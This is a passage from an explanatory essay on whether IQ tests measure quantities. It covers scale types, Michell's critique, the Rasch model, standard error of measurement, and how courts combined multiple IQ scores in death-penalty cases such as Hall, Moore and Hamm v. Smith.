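If test results can't show whether *g* is a real thing, researchers could look for evidence outside the tests. Akbay argues in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that psychometrics has been circular because researchers rarely did this. Psychologists checked new tests against old ones and built their theories of intelligence from the correlations between tests, so nearly all the support for the theories came from tests too. Akbay contrasts this with the history of the thermometer. An early instrument, the thermoscope, responded to air pressure as well as temperature. Physicists eventually understood why and could separate the two because they had a theory of what they were measuring, not just more thermoscopes.

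Akbay thinks Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory might break the circle. Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the theory in 2007, and it links intelligence to a network of regions towards the back and front of the brain. Akbay admits that the theory takes its basic concepts from psychometrics, but thinks it can make progress to the extent that it goes beyond them, because it draws on a much richer set of observations.

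A correlation between brain scans and IQ is not enough to remove the circularity. Brain size correlates about 0.4 with intelligence in adults, according to Tredoux, which leaves 84% of the variation unaccounted for. We would expect some correlation of this kind under all three explanations. An index made from many abilities will correlate with any part of the brain that several of those abilities use, just as a share index correlates with the price of oil. If scientists choose brain regions because those regions are associated with high test scores, they are still using the tests to define intelligence.

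Another problem is that people's brains may not all be organised in the same way. Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, think the hierarchy of abilities probably does not hold within most individuals. Verbal and numerical skill could be closely connected in one person and almost separate in another, and a factor analysis of a whole group's scores would not show the difference.

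Scientists would have more convincing evidence if they found a property of the brain that they could identify and measure without IQ tests, and that explained why particular people find particular questions hard. Ideally, changing that property would also improve performance on many different kinds of tests at once. If researchers found such a property, they could ask how much of it a child has. For now, they have a dimension along which people's test results differ, and it is not obvious that a position on that dimension is an amount of anything.

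## Whether the numbers express amounts or only an order

Binet denied that his scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities can't be laid on top of one another as lengths can. He and Simon wrote in 1905 that the scale gives only "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", but added that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure". The psychologist Joel Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, reports that Lewis Terman underlined the words about a hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" By 1914 one of the scale's advocates was writing that Binet had wanted to measure intelligence much as a foot rule measures height.

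Suppose three ten-year-olds score 100, 115 and 130. If the scores give only an order, the third child is ahead of the second and the second is ahead of the first. If they express amounts, the two gaps in intelligence are also equal. Norming makes the gaps equal in standard deviations: each is one standard deviation, or 8 marks on the test in the first example. But it doesn't show that going from 32 marks to 40 takes as much extra intelligence as going from 40 to 48.

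### Four kinds of scale

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that they differ in which changes can be made to the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Category | 1 for alive, 2 for dead | Any swap of labels |
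| Ordinal | Order | Mohs's scale, on which harder minerals scratch softer ones | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Ratio | All of this, and how many times greater one thing is than another | Metres | Multiplying by a positive number |

A conclusion follows from the numbers only if it stays true under every rescaling that preserves the information in them. A room at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Like the Celsius scale, the IQ scale has no natural zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Hardly anyone disputes that, but there is disagreement about whether IQs form an interval scale or only an ordinal one.

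Whether scores express amounts or only an order matters when we average them. Suppose the two children in group A score 90 and 130, and the two in group B both score 108. Group A has the higher mean, 110 to 108. If the 130 were 120 instead, nobody's rank would change, but A's mean would fall to 105, below B's. If the scores express only an order, both sets of numbers describe these children equally well, and we can't tell from them which group is more intelligent on average.

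Some comparisons hold under any such change. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, gives the condition, which comes from statistics and economics. At every score, the share of group A at or below that score must be no larger than the share of group B, and at some scores it must be smaller. When the groups are the same size, we can check this by ordering each group from lowest to highest and comparing the scores pair by pair. If A's children score 110 and 130 and B's score 108 and 108, A has the higher score in both pairs, and no stretching of the scale can put B ahead. In the earlier example, each group had the higher score in one pair.

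Comparisons of progress are less secure. If a school programme raises weak pupils from 80 to 90 and strong pupils from 120 to 126, it has helped the weak pupils more only if a point represents about the same improvement at 80 as at 120.

### Orders whose steps differ in kind

Psychologists usually treat test scores as if they formed an interval scale. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses them of doing so without evidence. He calls a science pathological when its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and don't notice they are doing so. In psychometrics, the hypothesis is that mental attributes are quantities. He thinks Stevens made this hypothesis easy to overlook by defining measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", so that anyone who assigns numbers by a rule is measuring something. He also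 thinks psychologists wanted the hypothesis to be true because numbers made their field look like physics and helped it win research grants.

Psychologists could have bad motives for believing the hypothesis and still be right, but Michell also argues that it is probably false. For levels to form an order, exactly one of any two different levels must be higher, and if a is above b and b is above c, then a must be above c. In a quantity, the levels must also add up, so that whenever a is greater than b, there is some amount c such that a = b + c. For example, five metres exceeds three metres by two metres, which is also a length that we can compare with any other.

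Michell uses an example from Immanuel Kant to show that an order need not be a quantity. The concepts animal, vertebrate, mammal, primate and human have a definite order, because each is more specific than the one before. But vertebrates differ from other animals in a different way than humans differ from other primates, so it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger. Michell calls this a heterogeneous order and thinks Binet meant something similar by "diverse intelligences", though he admits he has no direct evidence of what Binet had been reading.

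He argues that tests of ability also produce orders of this kind. Suppose a mathematics test asks children to add 27 and 15, then to find three-quarters of 20, then to solve 3x + 5 = 20. A child who can answer the first question has to understand fractions to answer the second, and then learn to work with an unknown to answer the third. If these steps differ in kind, neither is larger than the other, and a teacher would learn more from a list of what the child can do than from her score. A lesson that helps children at one level might not help those at another.

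The quantity objection is the claim that mental attributes can't be measured because they aren't quantities. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, finds several arguments under that name, some much worse than others. One is that a quantity in a whole object must be the sum of the quantities in its parts, as the length of a plank is. This would rule out temperature, since combining two buckets of warm water doesn't make hot water. Another relies on what people can imagine. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries thought it "simply unfathomable" that one pain could be exactly ten times as strong as another, although Gustav Fechner, whose measurements of sensation von Kries was attacking, evidently could imagine such things.

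Michell's argument is better than these, but Larroulet Philippi points out that it relies on treating mathematical ability as only a collection of skills. Many psychometricians consider the ability an unobserved property that produces the skills. Michell himself observes that ice, water and steam differ in kind while their temperatures differ only in amount. Similarly, knowing fractions and knowing algebra might differ in kind while the mathematical ability that produces them differs only in amount.

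Only someone who accepts a common-cause model can give this reply. If *g* is an index of abilities that overlap or help one another grow, no single property lies behind the scores, so children can't have amounts of one, and Michell's description is closer to the truth. Even under a common-cause model, the property might come in degrees that can't be added together. Larroulet Philippi concludes that the quantity objection doesn't prove measurement impossible, but that the optimists still have to show they can measure intelligence.

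### Testing for amounts

Physicists used to argue that measurement requires a way of combining things. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but two children with IQs of 100 can't be combined to make one with an IQ of 200. The physicist Norman Campbell made this argument against psychologists in 1940. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement is possible without combining things. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, starts from only the order of the results when two attributes jointly affect a third.

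On a test, the two attributes could be the children's ability and the easiness of the questions, and the result could be the percentage of children who answer correctly. We then check whether we can give each level of ability and each question a number so that adding the two numbers always puts the results in the right order. If the results meet certain conditions, such numbers exist and form an interval scale.

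The best-known condition is double cancellation. Let a, b and c be levels of ability, let x, y and z be questions, and let (a, y) be the success rate of children at level a on question y. Then

if (a, y) is at least (b, x), and (b, z) is at least (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least (c, x).

To see why, write f for the number given to an ability and g for the number given to a question. If success depends on their sum, the two "if" clauses say that

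f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

Add the two lines together. Both f(b) and g(y) appear on each side, so they cancel, leaving

f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x)

which is the required conclusion. These invented results break the rule:

| | x (hardest) | y | z (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (weakest children) | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| b | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| c (strongest children) | 65% | 70% | 90% |

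Stronger children do better on every question, and every group finds the questions hard in the same order. Suppose that performance depends on the sum of ability and easiness. The weakest children do better on y than the middle group does on x (45% against 40%), so moving from x to y must add more than moving from a to b. The middle group does better on z than the strongest group does on y (75% against 70%), so moving from y to z must add more than moving from b to c. Both steps in easiness together should then outweigh both steps in ability, and the weakest children should do better on the easiest question than the strongest do on the hardest. They do worse (60% against 65%), so no amounts of ability and easiness can produce this table by addition. Changing the 60% to 68% would be enough to satisfy the condition.

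Researchers have seldom run such tests on real data. Perline, Wright and Wainer applied them to two data sets in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979). One covered 490 released prisoners and nine facts about each, such as whether he had finished school. The prisoners' records failed badly, and even the order of difficulty was inconsistent in places. Among men with four favourable facts, 24% had finished school and 12% had no more than two previous convictions. Among those with six, the figures were 28% and 64%, so the "harder" item in the first group was the easier one in the second. The other data set, Danish soldiers' answers to an intelligence test, had no comparable problems.

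In 1993 Stankov and Cregan varied memory load and motivation while people completed series of letters. Their results also met the conditions, but their tables had only three rows and three columns. If the rows and columns of such a table are already in order, its nine entries can be ranked in 42 ways, 36 of which satisfy double cancellation. A ranking picked at random from the 42 would pass six times out of seven, so passing is weak evidence of quantity.

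A stricter test went less well in 2011, when Andrew Kyngdon examined reading scores using Lexile, an American system that rates a text's difficulty by the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. The conditions held only after he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the Lexile ratings. Small violations can arise by chance, because success rates in a sample are never exact. But the evidence is thin and mixed, so psychologists have little reason to assume that ability is a quantity.

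### What the Rasch model adds

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that allows for chance from the start. If a child's ability is θ and a question's difficulty is b, the probability of a correct answer is

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where e is about 2.72. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. The odds of success, meaning the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, are e^(θ − b), so their logarithm is simply θ − b.

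The model implies that the ratio between two children's odds of answering correctly is the same on every question. Suppose Clara has an 80% chance on one question and David has 50%. Her odds are 4 to 1 and his are 1 to 1, so hers are four times as good. On a harder question, where David has only a 20% chance, his odds are 1 to 4. Clara's must again be four times as good, or 1 to 1, which gives her a 50% chance. Rasch called this independence from the choice of question "specific objectivity". If real tests had it, two schools could compare their pupils even if they had used different questions.

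In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty, so Perline and colleagues describe the model as a practical form of conjoint measurement. They used a computer to search for the rescaling that would make the prisoners' results most nearly additive. The resulting estimates of each group's "ability" to complete parole correlated 0.997 with those from the Rasch model.

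Psychometricians disagree about whether a model's good fit shows that an attribute is a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that it supports this indirectly, because researchers suppose that ability is a quantity, derive predictions from the model, and could find that the predictions fail. Michell replies that test makers usually throw out the questions that don't fit. Doing this for long enough will produce a test that fits, whether or not the ability is a quantity.

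Data can fit a model well overall and still violate one of its assumptions, as the prisoners' data did. By the usual statistic, they fitted the model rather too well, and only one of the nine items fitted badly on its own. But a more specific test found that six of the items differed in difficulty between low and high scorers, while the model assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for both groups.

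Michell also finds a paradox in the model. If all luck and lapses of attention were removed from a test, each child would correctly answer every question up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. We could rank the children from such results, but we could not work out the distances between them. The distances in the Rasch model therefore come entirely from the children's inconsistency, which suggests that they are produced by error and are not real differences in ability.

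A defender of the model could answer that chance in it need not be error. Radioactive atoms decay at random, and physicists learn something real about them from how often they decay. But physicists have a theory of why decay is random. Psychologists would also need to explain why a child with a certain ability solves a certain problem 73% of the time, rather than always or never.

Even if the data fit Rasch's model perfectly, we would still have to choose a scale. Michell shows that we can replace each ability θ with e^θ, and each difficulty b with e^b, without changing any of the model's predictions. The probability of a correct answer then depends on ability divided by difficulty. Three children at 0, 1 and 2 on Rasch's scale are evenly spaced, but on the new scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The American psychometrician Susan Embretson defends Rasch's version on practical grounds, because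 equal differences on it always mean equal changes in the logarithm of the odds of success. That is a good reason to choose it, but it doesn't establish that equal differences on the scale are equal differences in ability.

### Thermometers and earthquakes

Optimists often point out that temperature also began as a rough order from cold to hot, and that the first instruments, thermoscopes, showed only which of two things was hotter. Medieval followers of Aristotle argued that each degree of heat was a different quality, much as Michell says of ability, and they were wrong.

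Early thermometer makers needed a thermometer they already trusted to find out which fluid expands evenly, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of coordination. Liquids expand at different rates, and the differences vary with temperature, so two thermometers can agree at both ends of the scale and disagree in the middle. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which liquid is right until people choose one as the standard.

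Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that scientists did not choose their standards arbitrarily. They never found a starting point free of assumptions, but they kept correcting those standards as the theory of heat improved.

Intelligence tests face the same problem. A vocabulary test might put three children at 100, 115 and 130, while a pattern test puts them at 100, 110 and 130. The tests agree on the order but not on the gaps, and psychologists have no independent way to tell which gaps are right. Physicists could make progress because they found laws that relate temperature to pressure, volume and heat and yield exact predictions. Nobody has found such laws for intelligence. As Michell points out, no psychological theory explains what would make one question require exactly twice as much ability as another.

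Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquakes are a closer parallel, since seismologists, like psychologists, study something complicated that they can't easily experiment on. Early scales graded earthquakes by effects such as panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground. These effects differ in kind, much as the questions on a test do. In 1935 the American seismologist Charles Richter proposed that each earthquake has a magnitude that affects how far the needle of a particular kind of seismometer swings. Because other things also affect the swing, he corrected for distance from the earthquake and used only earthquakes in Southern California, where he assumed that the rock and the type of earthquake varied little.

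This made his proposal testable. After the correction, stations in different places should assign the same magnitude to the same earthquake. The ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should also be the same at every distance. Seismologists ran into problems when they extended the scale to other regions and depths, and by solving them they learned more about earthquakes and devised better scales.

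Lexile is one of the few psychological projects that resemble this. Because it specifies what makes a text difficult, researchers can check whether a pupil gets the same reading score from easy and hard texts, and whether the ratio between two pupils' odds stays constant. Kyngdon's result suggests that the ratings need revising, but Richter's scale did too. Larroulet Philippi claims only that Lexile's makers took a risk that most test makers avoid, not that Lexile has succeeded. The measurement of intelligence might develop as that of temperature did, but researchers would have to propose in numbers what makes questions hard and change their theory when its predictions fail, which few of them do at present.

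### Between an order and a measure

Averaging the scores is often reasonable, and many researchers get useful results from it. Michell concedes that most practical decisions about test scores require only their order. For example, a school that admits every child above 115 to a fast class doesn't need to know how far above 115 each child is.

Correlations also usually change little when the gaps between scores are stretched moderately. Suppose five children score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on two tests, giving a correlation of 1. If we change the top score on one test to 10, the last gap becomes six times as large as the others, but the correlation falls only to 0.89. Uneven spacing is therefore unlikely to explain why mental tests tend to correlate. Averages of groups that score close together are less reliable under such changes, as the example of 90 and 130 showed.

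In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi argues that the usual rule against averaging scores from anything short of an interval scale is too strict, because it treats the spacing of every scale as either perfectly even or completely unknown. We could be sure that averages are uninformative only if we believed the intervals were wildly unequal, and researchers rarely have grounds for believing that. Friedrich Mohs, whose hardness scale is the textbook example of an ordinal scale, thought its steps were not very unequal except for the last one, and later measurements largely confirmed this.

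Even rough knowledge of the spacing between scores can settle a comparison. In the example where group A scored 90 and 130 and group B scored 108 and 108, one child in A is 18 points below the children in B and the other is 22 points above. A's average is therefore higher as long as a point above 108 is worth more than about 82% of a point below it, so a modest difference in spacing could reverse the result. If A's scores were 100 and 130 and B's were 104 and 104, A would stay ahead unless points above 104 were worth less than about 15% of points below it, which is much harder to believe.

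Larroulet Philippi also describes a scale on which we know only that each further point is worth no more than the one before. Suppose group A scores 100 and 120, and group B scores 90 and 125, so A has the higher average. If the scale were only ordinal, we could change the 125 to 160 and put B ahead. Here that change isn't allowed, because it would make the top points worth more than the ones below them, and A stays ahead under every change that is allowed. He defends some comparisons of groups on ordinal scales at greater length in *Against Prohibition* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2025).

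For IQ, this suggests reporting how uneven the scale would have to be to change a conclusion. Researchers who find a large difference between two groups of children could show that the difference would hold under any plausible spacing of the scores. They probably couldn't show this for a finding that weak pupils gained slightly more than strong ones, because it compares points from opposite ends of the scale, and nobody has yet shown that those points are worth the same.

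## How precisely one person can be placed

Even if every IQ point represented the same amount of intelligence, the ten-year-old's score of 115 would still partly reflect luck. Psychometricians use a formula to estimate how far a single score is likely to be from what they call the person's true score.

### The true score

The usual theory keeps Spearman's split of an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

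X = T + E

The true score is the expected value of X, its average over a very long run of repetitions. The expected value of a die roll, for example, is 3.5. But people, unlike dice, remember the questions, learn from them and get tired. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom describes how Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who wrote the standard textbook on the theory in 1968, dealt with this problem. They borrowed a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erasing his memory of the question each time. Mr Brown's true score is the proportion of times he says yes. A child's true IQ is the average the child would score if an examiner could give the test endlessly and erase the child's memory of it each time.

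Nobody can carry out this experiment, but a more serious problem is that even a nonsensical test has a true score. Borsboom imagines a test that asks people whether they would like to be a military leader, what a simple sum comes to, and whether they are over six feet tall, and then multiplies the total by the number of letters in their name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and it would even be very reliable, because scores would differ far more between people than between one person's attempts. So having a true score on an IQ test doesn't show that a child has an amount of intelligence.

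The true score can also be wrong about an attribute that exists. Suppose a test for Alzheimer's disease scores a positive result as 1 and a negative result as 0. It detects 80% of the people who have the disease and misses the rest because of random equipment faults. The correct score for a patient with Alzheimer's is 1, but the patient's true score is 0.8.

In test theory, errors cancel out by definition, because an error is the distance between a person's score and their own average over imagined repetitions of the test. Astronomers who average several sightings of a planet have to assume that their errors cancel out, and they could be wrong. A girl's panic lowers her true score if she panics in every test, but it counts as error if she panicked only last Tuesday. Borsboom objects that the thought experiment doesn't settle which circumstances may change between repetitions, so theorists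 can call almost anything random error by imagining that it varies.

### The standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement, or SEM, is the typical size of the error in one person's score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The share of the variance in scores that comes from random error is 1 − reliability. Multiplying the square root of that share by the standard deviation gives the standard error of measurement (SEM) in points. With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95, the SEM is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points.

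A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 SEMs, here 6.6 points, on either side of the score. For a score of 115, it runs from about 108 to 122. If psychologists built intervals this way for everyone who took the test, about 95% of the intervals would contain the person's true score. With one SEM on either side, which gives about 112 to 118 for a score of 115, about 68% would.

Comparing two people is harder, because both scores contain error. Suppose one child scores 105 and another 100. The typical error in the difference is √2 × 3.35, or 4.7 points, so the 5-point gap is only slightly larger than the error. If errors follow the bell curve and we know nothing else about the children, the chance that the first has the higher true score is about 85%. For a gap of one point it is 58%, and for ten points 98%. A school that ranks thirty pupils by IQ will therefore put many adjacent pupils in the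 wrong order, though it can easily tell the top of the list from the bottom.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. In a selective school where IQs have a standard deviation of only 7.5, the same 3.4-point error would reduce the reliability from 0.95 to 0.80. Reliability falls because the pupils' scores are closer together, even though the test measures each pupil's IQ just as precisely.

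### Tests, days, examiners and effort

Test makers often estimate reliability from a single sitting, by checking how well scores on one half of the questions agree with scores on the other. A headache lowers a child's score on both halves, so they still agree and the headache doesn't count as error. Testing children again on another day would reveal its effect, but as Borsboom points out, the theory doesn't determine whether to wait a day, a month or a year. Over a long gap, children can change. If they all gain five points, the correlation between the two sittings stays the same, but if some gain more than others, it falls as though the test were unreliable.

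Switching to another test adds uncertainty. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.95 and differ only by random error, about 14% of people will get scores at least 7 points apart. If the tests correlate 0.90 because each also measures something the other doesn't, about 30% will. If one child scores 105 on one of these tests and another child scores 100 on the other, the chance that the first child is really ahead on what both tests measure is about 77%, compared with 85% if the tests differed only by random error.

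The SEM also does not include errors that affect every question alike. An examiner may hurry a child throughout the test, or the publisher may still be using norms that are decades old, which tend to inflate scores.

Effort is harder to assess. In 2011 the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues pooled experiments in which researchers had offered some people rewards for doing well on an IQ test. The rewards raised scores by an average of nearly 10 IQ points (0.64 standard deviations), and by more among people with below-average scores. Critics later pointed out that some of the largest effects came from the psychologist Stephen Breuning. Federal investigators had found his research on drug treatments to be fraudulent. In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three experiments with about 1,200 adults, in which payment raised scores by only about 2.5 points. The smaller figure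 is probably a better guide for ordinary adults. Neither figure applies directly to someone with a strong reason to do badly, such as a prisoner whose life depends on a low score.

### Atkins, Hall and Moore

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing people with intellectual disability. It left the states to decide who has such a disability. At Daryl Atkins's trial, one psychologist reported an IQ of 59, while another thought he was of at least average intelligence.

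Alabama requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties in everyday life (which the courts call adaptive deficits), and signs of both before age 18. The prisoner has to show that each is more likely true than not.

Freddie Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, and Florida refused to consider other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court ruled that states must take the standard error of measurement (SEM) into account and let a prisoner present other evidence if the range around a score reaches 70. It added that even consistent scores aren't conclusive, because the same flaw could affect every test. This is statistically right, since repeating a test reduces only errors that vary between occasions.

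*Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned a score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. A Texas court had dismissed the lower part of the range, reasoning that Bobby Moore was probably depressed and making little effort when he took the test. The Supreme Court replied that further sources of imprecision can't make the range narrower. Moore's average also depended on which scores a court accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) gives an average of 70.66 for six of his scores, but the Texas court accepted only two, 74 and 78, which average 76.

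### Joseph Smith's five scores

The Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) raised the question of how to deal with several scores at once, which *Hall* and *Moore* had left open. Alabama sentenced Joseph Smith to death for a murder he committed in 1997. He had scored 75 and 74 on tests at school, 72 before his trial, and 78 and 74 during his appeals. The school scores are some evidence that he wasn't faking later, since he had no death sentence to avoid as a child.

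A federal trial court called his IQ a "close case", considered how he coped with everyday life, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed in 2023, reasoning that his lowest score, 72, had a standard error of measurement of 3 points, so his IQ could be as low as 69. When the Supreme Court asked for clarification, the appeals court said it had assessed all the evidence together.

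Alabama appealed again, arguing in its *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2025) that no way of combining the five scores would give an IQ of 70 or below.

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Median | 74 |
| Mean | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the five ranges, each 5 points either way | 73 to 77 |
| Composite | About 73 or 74, depending on how closely the tests correlate |
| Highest score | 78, with a range of 73 to 82 |
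| Clinical judgement | Disabled, according to Smith's experts; not disabled, according to Alabama's |

The median is easy to calculate and isn't affected by one bad day. But it would still be 74 if Smith's lowest score had been 52, so it leaves out evidence that might matter.

The mean uses every score. If the errors are independent and each test has a reliability of 0.95, the SEM of the mean is 3.35 / √5, or 1.5 points, and the 95% interval is 71.7 to 77.5. Joel Schneider, a psychologist whose work both sides cited, calls this method "not quite right", and the composite shows why.

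The overlap method gives a narrower range when the tests disagree, when it should give a wider one. Two scores of 70 and 80, each with a margin of 5 points either way, overlap only at 75, which looks perfectly precise. Five scores of 74 with the same margin would overlap from 69 to 79.

Alabama defended using the highest score by arguing that stress or lack of effort can make people score below their ability, but they can't fake being cleverer than they are. Although people can't fake a higher score, they can get one by luck. On five tests with an SEM of 3.4, a person's highest score will on average be nearly 4 points above their true score, and their lowest nearly 4 points below. Someone with a true score of 70 would typically have a best score of about 74.

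Relying on the lowest score is at least as bad. Someone with a true score of 80 who took five such tests would have a 57% chance of getting at least one 95% interval that reached 70. More people would qualify if they took more tests.

Clinicians can use their judgement to account for things that no formula includes, such as a badly run test or uneven results within a test. The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025), which summarises a brief from disability organisations, says that having several IQ scores doesn't remove the need for a complete assessment. But competent experts can disagree about the same scores. Both lower courts admitted that Smith's case largely depended on which expert the judge believed.

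### A composite and its assumptions

Schneider proposes treating the five tests as parts of one very long test. Few people score around 75 on a single IQ test, and even fewer average around 75 on five, because most people who do badly on one do somewhat better on another. Averages of five scores therefore vary less than single scores, so the composite rescales the combined result to a standard deviation of 15.

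Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, a total of 127. If every pair of tests has the correlation r, the composite is

100 − 127 / √(5 + 20r)

If r is 0.85, the square root is 4.69 and the composite is 72.9, which is further from 100 than the average of 74.6. The composite and the average would be the same if all the tests correlated perfectly.

With a reliability of 0.95 for each test, the composite's SEM is 15 × √(0.25 / (5 + 20r)), or about 1.6 points.

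| Assumed correlation between tests | Composite | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 72.92 | 69.79 to 76.06 |
| 0.90 | 73.52 | 70.45 to 76.58 |

Only the first interval includes 70. Smith's answers are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from an assumption about the tests. Rounding can also matter. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025), a group that supported Alabama, counts any true score below 70.5 as a 70, because IQs are whole numbers. By that rule, both intervals reach 70.

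Smith took his tests over almost forty years, and nobody seems to know the right correlations between them. The foundation found a published correlation of 0.88 between the type of test he took at school and the one he took before his trial, and 0.90 between the two most recent tests, but none between the older tests and the newer ones. It therefore calculated one composite for the three older tests (73.3, with an interval of 70 to 77) and another for the two newer tests (75.7, with an interval of 72 to 79).

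The best estimate from a single score moves in the other direction, towards 100, because of regression to the mean. More people have true scores just above 75 than just below it, so a 75 is more often the result of bad luck than of good. With a reliability of 0.95, the best estimate is

100 − 0.95 × 25 = 76.25

The foundation made a similar calculation with the published error for Smith's first test and got an estimate of 76.1. It then updated the estimate after each later test, ending at 74.9, with a 0.01% chance that his true score was 70 or below. That chance is almost certainly too small, because the calculation treats the five tests as repeated attempts at the same test. If the two most recent tests differed only by their published errors, their scores would correlate at about 0.98, but the foundation reports a correlation of 0.90.

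These two adjustments estimate different things. The estimate of 76 is what Smith would probably average if he kept taking the first test. The composite shows how unusual his results are compared with those of other people who might take all five. The composite suits the legal line better, because an IQ of 70 is defined by how unusual it is: two standard deviations below average. But the composite contains some luck too. Adjusting it towards 100 to allow for this raises it from 72.9 to 73.2, and the lower end of its interval from 69.8 to 70.1, just above the line.

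### Sotomayor and Alito

On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without answering the question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the Court could not properly choose a method for combining the scores. Both sides agreed that the Constitution doesn't prescribe one, and none of the experts who testified, including Alabama's, had used any of the methods Alabama now proposed. She thought the trial court was right to consider each score with its margin of error and then look at the other evidence.

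Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the main group of dissenters, said courts could use a composite, a median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster, but not the bottom of the range around the lowest score. He was right on that point, because a true score is more likely to be near the middle of a confidence interval than at its edge, and five scores contain more information than the lowest one alone.

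Alito added in a footnote that because IQ scales are mathematical constructs, "there is no such thing as a 'real' IQ". A person does have a "true" IQ, he wrote, which is the expected value of their score over a long run of independent tests. This is Lord and Novick's definition, and it conflicts with his claim that a person's higher scores are probably more accurate. He reasoned that anxiety, tiredness and lack of cooperation lower a score, while nothing makes a test overestimate intelligence. But if the true IQ is a long-run average, some scores must be above it whenever others are below. His claim makes sense only if tests are meant to measure what a person can do at their best, which is much closer to the "real" IQ that he says doesn't exist.

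Sotomayor's statistics have a problem too. To show that experts disagree about higher scores, she cited an association of specialists in intellectual disability, which said that when several scores are all far below 100, the true score is probably even lower because of regression to the mean. Regression to the mean actually implies that the true score is probably closer to 100. A composite of several low scores is lower than their average because scoring that low on every test is rarer than scoring that low on one.

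The justices also disagreed about what everyday life can show about an IQ. The trial court had heard that Smith had trouble buying groceries and had not kept a bank account. Alito argued that if Texas couldn't use Moore's depression to raise the estimate of his IQ, Smith couldn't use his trouble buying groceries to lower his. Sotomayor replied that the trial court hadn't adjusted any score, and had considered other evidence only because the ranges reached 70. Trouble buying groceries is weak evidence of what Smith would average on an IQ test, but it may be good evidence of whether he is disabled. How much it should count depends on whether the law treats the IQ as a requirement in itself or as evidence of a condition.

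A court can also reach different results from the same figures, depending on whether it asks if an IQ of 70 or below is possible or probable. With a correlation of 0.85, the composite's interval reaches 70, which under the approach in *Hall* would be a reason to hear more evidence. But the chance that the true composite is 70 or below is only about 3%, far short of the "more likely than not" standard that Alabama requires.

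States still choose the method. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life-or-Death Decision* warns that the outcome for a prisoner with an intellectual disability may therefore depend on where the case is heard.

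## Whether a score means the same across groups and generations

The margin of error around a score of 115 accounts for luck, but not for questions that are harder for some children than for others who reason just as well. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the attribute have the same expected score, whatever group they belong to. The groups might be boys and girls, speakers of two languages, or children born in 1980 and 2010.

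### One unfamiliar word

Suppose Emma lives by the sea and Felix lives inland. They are equally good at analogies, and each has a 70% chance of solving one if they know all the words. Their test has ten analogies, and both children know every word in nine of them. The tenth is "runner is to marathon as rower is to what?", and the right answer of the four choices is "regatta". Emma has watched regattas, but Felix has never heard the word and has to guess.

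- Emma's expected mark is 10 × 0.70 = 7.00.
- Felix's expected mark is 9 × 0.70 + 0.25 = 6.55.

If marks on the test have a standard deviation of 2, the difference equals about 3 IQ points. Three such questions would lower Felix's score by about 10 IQ points.

Test makers look for biased questions by comparing children from different groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. If 70% of coastal children get the tenth question right, but only 25% of inland children with the same marks on the other questions do, something other than skill at analogies is affecting the answers.

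The two groups' average marks would not show whether the test is biased. Suppose the coastal children are all like Emma, while the inland children are slightly better at analogies and solve 75% of those whose words they know. The inland children then average 9 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 7.00, the same as the coastal children, and the biased question has hidden a real difference. If instead everyone knows all the words, and coastal children solve 70% of the analogies and inland children 60%, the averages are 7 and 6 even though no question is biased. The equal averages of boys and girls on the 1937 Stanford-Binet therefore don't show that it is unbiased.

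### Structure, loadings and intercepts

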